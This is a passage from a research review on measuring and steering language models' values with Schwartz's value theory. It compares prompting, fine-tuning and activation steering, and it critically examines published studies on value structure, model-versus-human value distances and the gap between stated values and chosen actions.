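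Grok-4, Gemma-3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4 changed their answers a lot in both directions. Phi-4 and Claude Sonnet 4 changed theirs little, and their answers stayed close to normal even after strong requests to reject benevolence or universalism. This resistance limits how many users' values a model can represent, though a developer might want it for safety.

Attempts to raise or lower a value often had unequal effects. Hedonism and most of the rights could be raised but were hard to lower. Security was already high, so it had more room to fall than to rise. Conformity barely moved in either direction.

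Kim and colleagues call a model steerable if the measured strength of a value matches the requested strength. But +1 and +2 are relative instructions rather than scores on the scale from −10 to +10, so their results don't establish that a model can reach a specified score. They do show that stronger requests often have stronger effects.

### What happens with several values at once?

Requests for two similar values combined roughly as expected. Asking for more of one value than the other shifted the result toward that value. When the values conflicted, models tended to favour one at the expense of the other. When Kim and colleagues asked for strong rejection of two conflicting values, one often fell sharply while the other fell little or even rose slightly.

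They also gave models five values at strengths of +2, +1, +1, −1 and −2, and varied which value got which strength. The value at +2 largely determined the result. Negative requests usually weakened a value without reversing it. With universalism at +2 and benevolence at −2, benevolence ended up near neutral. When universalism was at +2, conformity could fall even if the prompt asked for more of it.

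These interactions matter because a full target vector covers ten or more values at once. They are also a reason to select a few values for each question, though two conflicting values can still interfere with each other.

### Does a value profile help to predict opinions?

Kim and colleagues tested this with OpinionQA, a collection of US survey questions with answers from 22 demographic groups. They used 5 percent of the data to build a value profile for each group, then had models predict the group's most common answer to a question. Compared with naming the group alone, the profile raised average accuracy from 56.6 to 59.1 percent for Qwen3, from 51.2 to 55.7 percent for Phi-4 and from 56.8 to 59.1 percent for GLM-4.

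The averages combine very different results. Phi-4's accuracy for religious groups rose from 44.5 to 57.4 percent, but it fell for groups defined by region, education or income. GLM-4 did worse with the profile on four of the eight kinds of group, while Qwen3 improved on all eight.

The profile also has an advantage in this comparison because it contains information from the group's own answers. Giving the model a sample of those answers directly would test whether summarising them as values adds anything.

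### Picking the cheapest intervention

In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues look for the easiest way to change each value. They treat a model's expressed values as the result of its trained weights, the situation in the prompt, and any reasoning it writes before answering.

Researchers measured the effect of prompts by placing survey questions in situations with five levels of economic pressure, social norms, risk and hierarchy. They approximate the size of the change in a value as |χ|p − γp², where p is the pressure from 0 to 1, χ is the initial response, and γ makes the change level off. If χ were 0.4 and γ were 0.2, half the maximum pressure would move the value by 0.15 and full pressure by only 0.20. Power, stimulation and hedonism responded most to the situations, and universalism and benevolence responded least.

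Asking models to reason step by step had smaller average effects. On a scale from 0 to 1, it raised hedonism by 0.056 and achievement by 0.047, and lowered power by 0.014. It also made models about 12 percent less responsive to the situations overall, though more responsive to risk.

Zhang and colleagues' "Alignment Prescription" tries a prompt first, then step-by-step reasoning, then fine-tuning or DPO, and finally more pre-training, which is the most expensive. It is meant to stop at the first method that moves the value by more than a threshold. The table gives the size of each shift, and its training columns show the larger effect of fine-tuning and DPO.

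| Value | Llama3.2-3B: prompt | Reasoning | Training | Prescribed | Qwen2.5-7B: prompt | Reasoning | Training | Prescribed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 0.165 | 0.500 | 0.835 | Training | 0.330 | 0.330 | 0.835 | Training |
| Achievement | 0.568 | 0.667 | 0.890 | Prompt | 0.653 | 0.307 | 0.542 | Prompt |
| Hedonism | 0.512 | 0.512 | 0.492 | Prompt | 0.600 | 0.246 | 0.624 | Prompt |
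| Stimulation | 0.500 | 0.750 | 1.000 | Prompt | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.875 | Training |
| Self-direction | 0.292 | 0.628 | 0.632 | Prompt | 0.563 | 0.320 | 0.524 | Prompt |
| Universalism | 0.240 | 0.366 | 0.390 | Reasoning | 0.296 | 0.126 | 0.264 | Prompt |
| Benevolence | 0.600 | 0.724 | 0.763 | Prompt | 0.522 | 0.224 | 0.620 | Prompt |
| Tradition | 0.203 | 0.323 | 0.551 | Training | 0.192 | 0.143 | 0.227 | Pre-training |
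| Conformity | 0.263 | 0.266 | 0.336 | Prompt | 0.275 | 0.117 | 0.169 | Prompt |
| Security | 0.229 | 0.321 | 0.393 | Reasoning | 0.303 | 0.065 | 0.308 | Prompt |

A method counts as successful here if it shifts a value far enough in either direction. A prompt that lowered the value of power would count as effective even if the developer wanted to raise it. The table therefore shows how easily each value moves, not which method brings it closest to a target.

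Zhang and colleagues also apply their stated rule inconsistently. They prescribe training for power in Llama, even though reasoning moved it by 0.500, well above the 0.321 that was enough for security. They explain that they prescribe training when its effect is much larger than a prompt's. But they prescribe a prompt for stimulation in Llama, even though training moved it twice as far as a prompt did.

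Zhang and colleagues tested the prescriptions on a safety dataset, where 14 of 20 matched the least resource-intensive method that worked. A prompt was enough in 17 cases, so always recommending a prompt would have done better. The threshold also seems to have changed, since a shift of 0.240 was too small for universalism in the original table but 0.215 was enough for conformity in the test. All 20 DPO results are identical in the two tables, so the test probably reused them.

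In a separate demonstration, a prompt raised Qwen's power score from 0.44 to the target of 0.85, even though the table lists training as the recommended method for power. This is better evidence of control than the table, because the shift had a stated direction and end point. But the score comes from survey answers, and a model told to favour power may choose the matching options without changing the advice it gives.

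### Which route is most useful?

Prompting has been tested most broadly, on ten models in VALUEFLOW and three in the personalisation study. It also takes little compute and is easy to change and inspect. Its main weakness is that it depends on the model following the request, and the extent to which models did so varied widely between models and values.

LoRA can add to a prompt's effect, but it requires examples for every value and access to the model's weights. Poole and Jahanbakhsh report that their experiments took about 24 GPU hours and $900. Their adapters can serve many users, whereas BaseAlign retrains the model for each target. None of these studies tested LoRA and BaseAlign on the same target, so this comparison covers only computing costs.

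The case for activation steering is weaker. It also needs access to the weights, and researchers have to search for suitable layers and a suitable strength. Kim and colleagues found that it offered limited control, and in the personalisation study it reduced logical quality the most. A developer would do better to start with a prompt that names the relevant priorities, including the low ones, and add LoRA only if the prompt isn't enough.

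## Does changing one value change the others as in people?

Suppose a developer steers a model toward achievement. On Schwartz's circle of human values, power lies next to achievement and benevolence lies opposite, so a model that shares this structure should also come to favour power more and benevolence less. Developers could then predict such side effects and correct for them. If models don't share the structure, steering one value may change others in ways that nobody planned.

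The human evidence for the circle of values comes from differences between people, but in a model, researchers can change one value and measure the others. When models answer questionnaires as a person with one strong value, their answers follow the circle closely. The directions that represent values inside models match it more loosely, and there is only weak evidence that the circle predicts the side effects of alignment.

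### Answering as a person with one strong value

In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025) tested whether the correlations among a model's answers resemble those among people's. They gave six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, the 57-item PVQ 300 times with each of five prompts, and treated the results as if 300 people had answered. They then mapped the 19 values by how their scores correlated and compared the map with one based on Schwartz and Cieciuch's human data. They measured mismatch by adding up the squared distances between each value's positions on the two maps, so 0 is a perfect match.

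With only the standard instructions, the mismatch was between 0.42 and 0.92. The "value anchoring" prompt adds "Answer as a person that is" followed by a phrase describing one value, such as "obeying all rules and laws". This prompt reduced the mismatch to between 0.10 and 0.23.

The poor match without anchoring is less informative than it looks, because correlations need variation and the models' answers varied little from run to run. Asking a model the same questions 300 times does not give the variety of answers that 300 people would. Other ways of adding variety, such as names or short personal descriptions, usually helped less than anchoring. But for Gemma 2 27B at the higher of two randomness settings, giving an age, gender, job and hobby worked slightly better than anchoring (0.15 against 0.17, where lower is better). The circle can therefore appear even when the prompt mentions no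 values.

When a prompt anchored the models to one value, they scored that value highest and its neighbours similarly, and the scores fell with distance around the circle. The scores followed a smooth wave in five of the six models, but not in Gemma 2 9B. The prompt described only the anchored value, so the models filled in the rest of the profile themselves.

Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (*Teaching Values to Machines*, 2026) tested whether inducing values in this way also produces human-like behaviour. They told seven models to imagine being a person who greatly values something, such as power, then gave them the PVQ and five tests of behaviour and personality. To imitate a population, they mixed the answers from different value prompts, and used unprompted answers for the roughly 53 percent of people who have no single dominant value. The models' value maps then had a similarity of 0.77 to 0.88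 to the human map, where 1 is a perfect match.

The links between values and behaviour were less human-like. Yehudai and colleagues correlated each model's full pattern of links with the human pattern. The average correlation across models was 0.78 for a game about giving money to charity and 0.73 for everyday behaviour, but only 0.45 for choosing which causes to support and 0.39 for helping and sharing. On helping and sharing, Llama 3 8B's pattern had almost no correlation with the human one (−0.04).

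All of this "behaviour" consisted of test answers. A model has no everyday life, so its answers about how often it does something describe what the imagined person would do. The same value prompt came before both the PVQ and the behaviour tests, so it could have shaped each set of answers separately. Yehudai and colleagues make no claim about the models' inner psychology.

### Do value directions inside a model form a circle?

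In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) looked for the circle in the directions that activation steering adds to a model's activations. They built 26,428 samples covering 20 values, the 19 in the refined theory plus objectivity. Each sample contains a question, an answer that supports a value, and an answer meant to leave that value out. Most supporting answers came from human arguments in the Touché dataset, and a language model wrote the contrasting answers. A manual check found 89 of 100 generated answers valid.

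The study used seven steering methods to find directions from 200 samples per value. Four methods start from the difference between the model's activations on the two kinds of answer. Contrastive activation addition, the simplest, averages these differences. The other three optimise a direction to make the model choose the supporting answer, whether or not that direction reflects how the model represents the value.

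The researchers then compared the directions with an evenly spaced circle. With 20 values, each step around the circle is 18 degrees, so the predicted similarity of two values is

T = cos(18° × k)

where k is the number of steps between them by the shorter route. The prediction is 0.95 for neighbours, 0 for values five steps apart, and −1 for opposites. The actual similarity is the cosine of the angle between two directions, after subtracting the average of all 20. A rank correlation over all 190 pairs measures how well the predicted order matches the actual one.

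The table gives this correlation for Qwen3.5-9B before and after instruction tuning, which trains a base model to follow users' requests. The last two columns show how much steering increased the rate at which each base model chose the supporting answer, in percentage points.

| Method | Based on | Match to circle, base | Match to circle, tuned | Gain, Qwen base | Gain, Llama 3.1-8B base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
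| Sparse activation steering | Activation differences | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.0 | 19.9 |
| Contrastive activation addition | Activation differences | 0.46 | 0.24 | 11.7 | 17.6 |
| SphericalSteer | Activation differences | 0.40 | 0.20 | 9.4 | 17.6 |
| ODESteer | Activation differences | 0.27 | 0.21 | 9.7 | 6.6 |
| BiPO | Direct optimisation | 0.12 | −0.01 | 8.9 | 6.3 |
| OPT | Direct optimisation | 0.11 | 0.06 | 9.6 | 6.0 |
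| COLD-Steer | Direct optimisation | 0.03 | −0.06 | 5.5 | 7.5 |

On Qwen, two of the three direct methods steered about as well as most of the others, even though their directions barely resembled the circle. A developer can therefore move a model toward a value without using a direction that reflects how that value relates to others. On Llama, three of the methods based on activation differences gained more than twice as much as any direct method, which contradicts Abootorabi and colleagues' description of the two groups as comparable in steering performance.

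The match with the human pattern improved with model size. With contrastive activation addition, it rose from 0.25 in the smallest Qwen3.5 model tested to 0.46 in the largest. Instruction tuning weakened the match for every method, which matters because the chatbots people use are instruction-tuned.

### How close to the circle is 0.51?

A rank correlation of 0.51 means that directions for nearby values tend to be more alike than directions for distant ones, with many exceptions. The square of 0.51 is 0.26, so the circle accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the ranks. The researchers report odds of less than one in 10 trillion of getting this result by chance. That calculation treats the 190 pairs as independent, but they all come from the same 20 directions. Even so, a correlation this large is unlikely to be an accident.

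The study assumes that the values are evenly spaced, but Schwartz's theory specifies only their order. The study also places universalism between benevolence and self-direction, as Schwartz and colleagues predicted in 2012, although their data largely reversed that order. A model that matched people perfectly would therefore not score 1, so 0.51 may understate how human-like the directions are.

*Value Faces* (2026) provides a rough human comparison by analysing the values people showed in conversation. Correlations fell from 0.26 between neighbouring values to −0.17 between opposite ones, and their rank correlation with distance around the circle was −0.54. This rank correlation is about as strong as the best result for Qwen, though the two studies measured different things.

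The match could also look better than it is because Touché's annotators often gave an argument several value labels. The same argument can then help define two directions and make them more alike. When Abootorabi and colleagues repeated the analysis on a subset with more single-label arguments, the best Qwen method's score fell from 0.51 to 0.31. The model's unsteered activations also matched the circle less well on this subset, so the change in examples may explain part of the drop. Even in this subset, only about half of the arguments had a single label.

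The results also depend on the set-up. For contrastive activation addition on what appears to be the same Llama model, the paper reports 0.37 in one table and 0.50 in another. Differences of about 0.1 between methods or models may therefore mean little.

### Do neighbours rise and opposites fall?

Similar directions help predict side effects only if steering toward one value also changes the model's choices on related values. Abootorabi and colleagues steered the base versions of Qwen and Llama toward each value, tested them on the other 19, and averaged the effects at each distance around the circle. The effects declined with distance for the methods based on activation differences, with rank correlations of 0.33 to 0.83 on Qwen and 0.43 to 0.99 on Llama. For the direct methods, the correlations were at most 0.20 on Qwen and negative on Llama.

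The researchers describe this as lifting compatible values and suppressing opposing ones, but their adjustment makes "suppressing" hard to interpret. Some values are easier to raise than others, and some directions have larger effects overall, so they subtracted the value's average and the direction's average from each result. A negative number then means that a value changed less favourably than expected. Its raw score, which is what matters for a target vector, may still have risen.

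The match to the circle also predicted these effects only slightly better than ordinary steering success did. Across 14 combinations of method and model, the main measure of human-like side effects correlated at 0.84 with the match to the circle and at 0.78 with the gain on the target value. The gap was larger on a second measure, which used only the order of the effects. The test did not include instruction-tuned models, whose directions matched the circle less well.

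The circle also implies that two values influence each other equally, since the distance between them is the same in both directions. But when Kim and colleagues prompted for conformity and hedonism at once, conformity dominated. A developer would therefore need to know which value tends to dominate as well as how far apart the two are.

### The value alignment tax

AI researchers use "alignment tax" for the abilities a model loses when they align it. *Value Alignment Tax* (Chen and Shen, 2026) extends the idea to unplanned changes in values. Chen and Shen had a language model generate 264 everyday scenes set in 12 countries. For each scene and each of 56 narrow values, the model generated one action that expressed the value and one that suppressed it, giving 29,568 samples. The tested models judged the actions on a five-point scale before and after alignment, and the researchers combined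 the results into scores for the ten basic values.

The gain is the average change in the target value. The side effect on another value is that value's average change divided by the size of the gain. If security is the target and rises by 0.20 while stimulation falls by 0.10, the side effect on stimulation is −0.5. A developer would need this number to correct a target vector.

Chen and Shen's main results use a different measure, which tracks whether values change together from one sample to the next. If R is the table of correlations between the changes in each pair of values, the overall tax is

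nVAT = √(sum of squared entries of R) / √10

Correlating changes in one value with changes in another can miss a large side effect. If alignment lowered stimulation by exactly 0.10 in every sample, the average would show the loss, but there would be no variation to correlate with changes in security. The tax also counts helpful and harmful changes alike.

They used prompts to steer four models, mainly toward more security or toward less power, stimulation or hedonism. The gains ranged from −0.18 (a change in the wrong direction) to 0.83, while the tax stayed between 0.09 and 0.15. When steered on hedonism, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained 0.83 and GPT-4o-mini gained 0.06, both with a tax of 0.13, so a larger gain did not necessarily bring a larger tax.

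These figures cannot follow the formula exactly as written, because each value correlates perfectly with itself, which alone would make the tax at least 1. If Chen and Shen left out these self-correlations, as they do in their heatmaps, a tax of 0.12 corresponds to a typical correlation of only 0.04 between two values. We can't tell whether that correlation is meaningful without knowing how large the tax would be if the values changed independently.

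Chen and Shen also compared fine-tuning with DPO on a small Qwen model. They write that fine-tuning reached higher gains with only a modest rise in tax. This matches the results for stimulation, where fine-tuning's average gain was 0.253 against 0.081 for DPO, at almost the same tax. For power, fine-tuning had a lower tax (0.118 against 0.135) but produced no gain on average (−0.011).

Chen and Shen's claim that the tax "recovers" Schwartz's circle is not convincing. They scored each value by how strongly it moved with all the others, placed the scores on a circle already in Schwartz's order, and saw that high scores clustered, often around conformity, tradition and security. But these scores don't show which values moved together. A proper test would check whether the links in R weaken with distance around the circle. Chen and Shen report that strong links often join distant values. Some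 of the negative links could be the conflicts that Schwartz's theory predicts, but there are positive links between distant values too.

One of Chen and Shen's examples doesn't fit the circle of values. At a crowded health fair, a model first chose to guide families to services and watch their children. When prompted to suppress power, it chose to wait quietly and let the families manage alone. Benevolence lies roughly opposite power on the circle, so suppressing power should have made the model more inclined to help. The model seems to have treated taking charge and being useful as the same thing. Chen and Shen selected the example for its large change, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

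The labelled actions do avoid one source of error. Chetvergov and colleagues found that models reading a text often mistake one value for a neighbouring one. When a model scores free-form answers, such mistakes can make a neighbouring value appear to rise even if it has not changed.

### Predicting side effects from a model's own answers

Developers could also learn the links between values from the model they want to steer. Kang, Wang and colleagues did this for two small models, Gemma-2B and Llama 3-8B, in *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?* (2025). They gave the models 100 invented roles, such as an energy manager with a certain personality type, and measured 17 values and traits. They also strengthened individual features found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates a model's activations into simpler parts. An algorithm used the resulting 2,525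 value profiles to graph which values seemed to influence which others.

They compared this graph with a reference graph, using new roles and questions. When one value changed, they checked how often the values downstream of it in each graph also changed, and how often the other values did.

| Test | Model's graph: expected to change | Model's graph: others | Reference graph: expected to change | Reference graph: others |
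|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, roles | 69% | 56% | 51% | 60% |
| Gemma, internal features | 57% | 51% | 43% | 53% |
| Llama, roles | 57% | 47% | 45% | 50% |
| Llama, internal features | 74% | 46% | 49% | 55% |

The model's own graph was right more often than the reference graph in all four tests, though many values changed unexpectedly. The reference graph did worse than chance, since the values it predicted would change did so less often than the others. Kang and colleagues conclude that models' value structures differ from human ones.

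GPT-4o drew the reference graph using Schwartz's theory, not human data, and several of the 17 items, such as social cynicism and resilience, are not among his basic values. The test also counts increases and decreases alike, so it cannot show whether opposing values fall. The word "causal" needs care too, because a role can influence many values at once without any of them influencing another.

Role prompts steered an average of 14.6 values in Gemma and 7.7 in Llama, while internal features steered just over four in each. Narrower interventions may therefore limit side effects more than a better theory of how values are related would.

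### Organised values or associations between words?

Models might follow the circle because they have an organised set of values, with stable priorities that shape their decisions. *Do LLMs Have Values?* takes this view and claims to find a "crystallized value core" in advanced models. Or they might follow it because they reproduce how people write about values. Texts about devout people often mention obedience and family and seldom mention thrill-seeking, so a model asked to play someone who obeys every rule would also rate tradition highly and stimulation low.

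The second explanation fits most of the evidence better. The questionnaire results are most human-like when a prompt asks the model to answer as a particular kind of person. Inside models, the circle is clearer before instruction tuning than after it. Tuning takes a model that has mainly learned to continue text by many different writers and gives it a more consistent way of answering, so if the circle came from the model's own priorities, one would expect it to be clearer after tuning.

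But simple word counts are probably not enough. Rozen and colleagues note that earlier studies found values in newspapers and social media, but not necessarily the relations between values that the theory predicts. They suggest that models may learn these relations from context, and that testing models at successive stages of training could show when the circle of values appears.

Instead of naming a value in the prompt, Yehudai and colleagues showed models a completed PVQ and tested whether their later answers fitted the profile it implied. Averaged over the behaviour tests, GPT-OSS-120B matched human patterns about as well with the questionnaire as with a named value (0.68 against 0.66), but Qwen3-235B did much worse (0.17 against 0.56). Some models can therefore infer a profile from examples, though a completed questionnaire still contains a lot of language about values.

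An easy test would be to measure how similar the descriptions of the 20 values are as ordinary text. If the circle no longer helped predict how similar the steering directions are after accounting for this text similarity, associations in language would be a sufficient explanation.

Decisions in which neighbouring values conflict would give better evidence. Suppose a nurse can keep a patient safe only by breaking a hospital rule. Security and conformity are neighbouring values, and people often write about safety and rules together. If steering a model toward security makes it follow the rule more often, the model is probably relying on that association. If the model instead breaks the rule to protect the patient, the steering has changed what it treats as important.

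## Where do current models lie in the value space, and can the measurement be trusted?

Where current models lie depends on the test. In the largest survey so far, most of the models with published distances lie further from the human average than a typical person does, and half of them rank stimulation first. In another test of the same ten values, models' rankings are close to the usual human one, with benevolence near the top and power near the bottom. Both tests rely on models' answers to survey-style questions, and there is little evidence that such answers predict what a model does in other situations.

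### The survey of 106 models

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang et al., September 2026) compared 106 models with about 95,000 people who answered the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, between 2017 and 2022. The models included 83 open ones, which anyone can download, and 23 closed ones, which are available only through a company's service. The newest, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, already have successors.

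The researchers used 242 survey questions on religion, politics, the economy and social life. These questions were not designed to measure Schwartz's ten values, so five language models independently marked which values each question involved, and a majority vote decided the final labels.

Each answer then becomes a number from 0 to 1. On the question of how important friends are, "very important" scores 1, "rather important" 0.66, "not very important" 0.33 and "not at all important" 0. A person's score for a value is the average over all the questions assigned to it. For a model, the researchers weight each answer's score by the probability that the model gives that answer. A model that answers "very important" 70 percent of the time and "rather important" 30 percent of the time scores about 0.90 on that question.

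Models often answer the same question differently when the situation changes, so Zhang and colleagues treat each model as a spread of positions instead of a single point. They ask every question in 625 situations, which combine four kinds of pressure (economic hardship, social norms, risk to the community and social rank) at five levels each.

With 242 questions and 625 situations, each model should receive 151,250 queries, which is close to the 150,000 in the abstract. That makes about 16 million for 106 models, but the methods section gives 31.8 million, or 300,000 per model. The study compares models with and without step-by-step reasoning, and asking everything both ways would double the total, but the researchers don't explain the figure.

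### How far are the models from people?

Zhang and colleagues grouped the people with similar value vectors into five types, then measured how far each type and 22 of the models lay from the average of all the people. The table ranks the types and models together by that distance.

| Person, group or model | Distance from human mean |
|---|---|
| Curious Idealist (37.1% of people) | 0.171 |
| Conventional Authority (14.4%) | 0.316 |
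| Driven Achiever (13.7%) | 0.322 |
| Hunyuan 7B | 0.410 |
| Quiet Conformist (24.4%) | 0.499 |
| Hunyuan 4B | 0.505 |
| Average person | 0.527 |
| Doubao 1.5 | 0.536 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.608 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.643 |
| Dynamic Challenger (10.5%) | 0.691 |
| Average open model | 0.752 |
| GPT-5 | 0.974 |
| Average closed model | 0.984 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.505 |

The original caption gives 0.527 as the average distance between people, but the column measures distance from the mean. The figure is more likely the average person's distance from the mean. Two random people are usually further from each other than from the mean, and with types this spread out, they should be more than 0.527 apart on average.

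The published average for closed models is also slightly off, since the 12 closed models in the original table average 0.949, not 0.984. The text mentions 21 models but the table has 22, so someone may have added a model without updating the averages. Leaving out Claude Opus 4.6 gives 0.980, close to the published figure. The error doesn't change the overall result.

Nine of the 12 closed models were closest to the Dynamic Challenger, the rarest human type, which scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction. Six of those nine are GPT models, so one developer accounts for much of the pattern. Only one of the 10 open models was closest to this type.

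To compare a model with a whole country, the researchers used a distance that takes account of both the average and the spread:

W² = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + S

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average value vectors of the model and the country, and S is larger when the spread of their answers differs more in size or direction. The largest distance between any two countries was 0.484, and most models were further than that from their nearest country. About 91.9 percent of the squared distance came from the first term, so models differ from countries mainly in their average answers and much less in how those answers vary.

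### Do models form a narrow cluster outside human variety?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that advanced models have "crystallized" into a compact set of values outside the range of human diversity, but there are several reasons in their own numbers to doubt this.

Both Hunyuan models are closer to the human mean than the average person is. About one person in ten belongs to a type whose centre is 0.691 from the mean, and six of the 22 models are closer to the mean than that. Many individuals must be further away. To show that a model lies outside the range of human values, researchers would have to report how many of the 95,000 people are at least as far from the mean as the model is, which can't be worked out from an average distance.

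The models are also far from one another. Gemini 2.5 Pro is 1.505 from the human mean and Hunyuan 7B is 0.410, so they are at least 1.095 apart, more than twice the largest distance between countries. Doubao and Gemini, both closed models, are at least 0.969 apart. The compact clusters appear in a two-dimensional map made with UMAP, which can distort the gaps between groups, as t-SNE can.

Individual models may still be narrow, in that one model's answers vary less than a country's. But only 11 of the 21 models the researchers counted gave answers that varied less than those from the least varied country.

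The case for a stable inner core also begins with an odd task, in which GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 had to predict which emoji belonged with a tweet. They often repeated the same wrong answer, and their consistency exceeded their accuracy by 0.39 and 0.53. This is evidence of a persistent bias, but such a bias is very different from a value such as security.

Most models' average answers are unlike those of any country. This finding is harder to dismiss, though the method could have produced part of it. People answered the survey in ordinary life, while models answered it in invented situations, and at most one of those situations had none of the four kinds of pressure. A model's average therefore includes its reactions to hardship, rank and danger, which the questions given to people never mentioned.

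The scoring formulas also differ. The formula for models subtracts answers to questions that count against a value, while the one for people averages the answers to all questions assigned to a value, without subtracting any. Suppose one question counts for tradition and another against it, and the answers score 0.8 and 0.2. The human formula gives 0.5, while subtracting the second answer and then averaging gives 0.3. A difference of 0.2 on all ten values would put a person and a model with identical answers √(10 × 0.2²), or 0.63, apart. It would also shift the average, which accounts for nearly all of the reported gap. The researchers may have reversed the scoring of some questions beforehand, in which case the formulas are only loosely written. Running the released code on one set of answers, first as a person and then as a model, would show whether the scoring differs in practice.

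### Does the survey measure Schwartz's values?

All five annotating models assigned the question about friends to stimulation and conformity, although benevolence would have been the obvious choice. Zhang and colleagues cite this unanimity as a sign of high confidence, but models can also agree because they share a mistake, as GPT-4's answers to five prompts could in FULCRA. Four of the five annotators were also among the models with published distances.

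The human results provide a better check because psychologists already know roughly what to expect. Schwartz and Bardi found that power ranks near the bottom in most cultures. On the new scale, the average person's top three values are universalism, power and conformity. A scale that ranks power second is probably not measuring what Schwartz meant by power. The type labels are also puzzling. The researchers describe the Curious Idealist as high on stimulation and self-direction, but neither is in that type's top three.

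Schwartz recommends centring each person's scores, but the formula for people doesn't do this, which may be part of the problem. The Quiet Conformist, which scores low on all ten values, could simply describe people who avoid strong answers. Without centring, a model that readily chooses "very important" would also score far from the human mean, whatever its priorities.

These objections cast more doubt on the names of the axes than on the gap between people and models. Both answered the same questions, so if the scoring was fair, their answers did differ. But developers choose targets by the names of the values, and raising a model's "stimulation" score on this scale could partly mean getting it to say that friends are important.

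### Choosing questions by what people value

*Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) instead uses people's own values to determine what each question measures. It began with 104 real requests for help or advice, taken from chatbot conversations, a Reddit forum on personal conflicts and the advice column Dear Abby. GPT-4o wrote five different replies to each request, which gave 520 items. The 681 participants completed the 21-item PVQ, and about 46 of them rated each reply by how similar it was to their own thoughts.

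If people who care more about tradition tend to agree with a reply, the reply counts as a measure of tradition, whether or not it mentions tradition. The researchers kept the 549 reply-value pairs with correlations beyond ±0.3. To score a model, they ask it the same question, how similar each reply is to its own thoughts, then average the ratings for each value and subtract the overall average.

The 44 models they tested mostly gave high scores to benevolence, security and self-direction, and low scores to power, achievement and tradition. Apart from security, this is close to the ranking that Schwartz and colleagues found in people. But Zhang and colleagues found that stimulation ranked first for nine of 12 closed models, and benevolence ranked in the top three for only one. Both sets of scores are meant to describe positions on the same ten axes, so either at least one set is wrong or the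 value names mean different things in each.

Value Portrait has the better claim to be trusted, since its items at least correlate with people's scores on a tested questionnaire. But the item selection probably introduced a good deal of noise. With 46 raters, a correlation beyond ±0.3 occurs by chance about 4 percent of the time. Testing 520 replies against ten values produces 5,200 correlations, so chance alone could account for up to about 220 of the 549 selected pairings. Testing the pairings with a new group of raters would show which ones replicate.

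Han and colleagues report good reliability, from 0.76 for tradition to 0.96 for power, well above the average of 0.57 for the 21-item PVQ when people take it. But reliability rises with the number of items, and Value Portrait has dozens per value on average, while the short PVQ has about two. High reliability also shows only that the items measure something in common, which could be a model's preference for a certain kind of reply.

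With the same method, people rated a sample of FULCRA's texts, and their own value scores supported the original labels for only 10 percent of the items. Han and colleagues attribute this to annotator bias. But a FULCRA label records which value an answer supports, while the new method records who agrees with the answer, so the two can differ without either being wrong. For example, a safety warning supports security even if carefree people also agree with it. The result matters more for national targets, because a model trained on FULCRA-style labels to match French survey answers might not say what French people think.

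Han and colleagues also had GPT-4o respond as people from different groups and compared its answers with those of 37,498 real respondents to the European Social Survey. GPT-4o scored 0.58 higher on tradition when answering as a man than as a woman, but among the real respondents, women scored 0.11 higher than men. The gap between the political left and right on hedonism was 0.74 for GPT-4o and 0.03 for the respondents. GPT-4o's answers seem to match stereotypes about the groups more closely than they match the groups' actual answers.

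Prompting a model to favour one value could also raise another value's score more. When the researchers prompted GPT-4o to favour benevolence, its benevolence score rose by 0.11 and its security score by 1.08. They take this as a sign that GPT-4o doesn't understand benevolence well. The benevolence items could equally be at fault, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

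### Do models choose actions that match their stated values?

Value Portrait uses realistic replies, but the models still rate themselves. *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, by Shen, Clark and Mitra, compares what models say about a value with the actions they choose. The study combines 12 countries with 11 topics, such as health or work, to make 132 scenarios. For each scenario and each of 56 narrow values, GPT-4o-mini and other models first stated whether they agreed with the value. In a separate task, they chose between two written actions, one that expressed the value and one that rejected it, from a set of 14,784.

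In one example, GPT-4o-mini disagreed with social power in the context of health in Nigeria but then chose the action that expressed it. The table gives the number of mismatches out of 7,392 comparisons.

| Model | Agreed with the value, chose against it | Disagreed, chose in favour | Mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 626 | 427 | 14.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 802 | 284 | 14.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 903 | 203 | 15.0% |
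| GPT-4o-mini | 415 | 729 | 15.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 497 | 695 | 16.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 789 | 413 | 16.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36 | 1,385 | 19.2% |

Shen, Clark and Mitra call the gap between models' statements and actions substantial because the F1 scores were low, from 0.179 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.564 for GPT-4o-mini. But in their table, statements and actions matched in more than 80 percent of cases. The figures differ because the F1 score covers only the "disagree" responses, which make up about 20 to 30 percent of the total, so a few hundred mismatches lower it a lot.

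The 80 percent is also less impressive than it sounds, because models responded in favour of a value about 70 to 80 percent of the time. A model that always chose the action in favour of the value would match its own statements in roughly that share of cases. GPT-3.5 Turbo nearly did this. Its figures imply that it disagreed with a value about 1,540 times and then chose the matching action in only about 155 of those cases, so its stated disagreement was almost no guide to its choices.

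The direction of the mismatches also varies. Claude Sonnet 4 more often endorsed a value and then chose against it, while GPT-3.5 Turbo did the opposite, so a developer can't adjust every model's questionnaire scores in the same way. The adjustment would also have to vary by context. For GPT-4o-mini, "choosing own goals" had the largest gap of any value in the Philippines but a small one in the United States.

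Some of the gap probably comes from flawed items. Annotators judged 88 percent of a sample of 90 actions to be correct, and even a few poorly written actions in every hundred would produce mismatches. Context can also justify a mismatch. For example, publicly criticising members of one's religious group when one disagrees with them counts as acting against loyalty, but a loyal person might sometimes do it.

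In the study's "action" task, a model picked one of two written descriptions, such as "I make decisions for my team", and nothing happened as a result. The study therefore compares two kinds of self-description. Since these disagree in about one case in six, it would be optimistic to expect them to match what a model does on a real task more closely. People also fail to live up to their stated values, but Shen and colleagues didn't give the two tasks to people, so we can't tell whether models are worse.

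### Ranking everything at once

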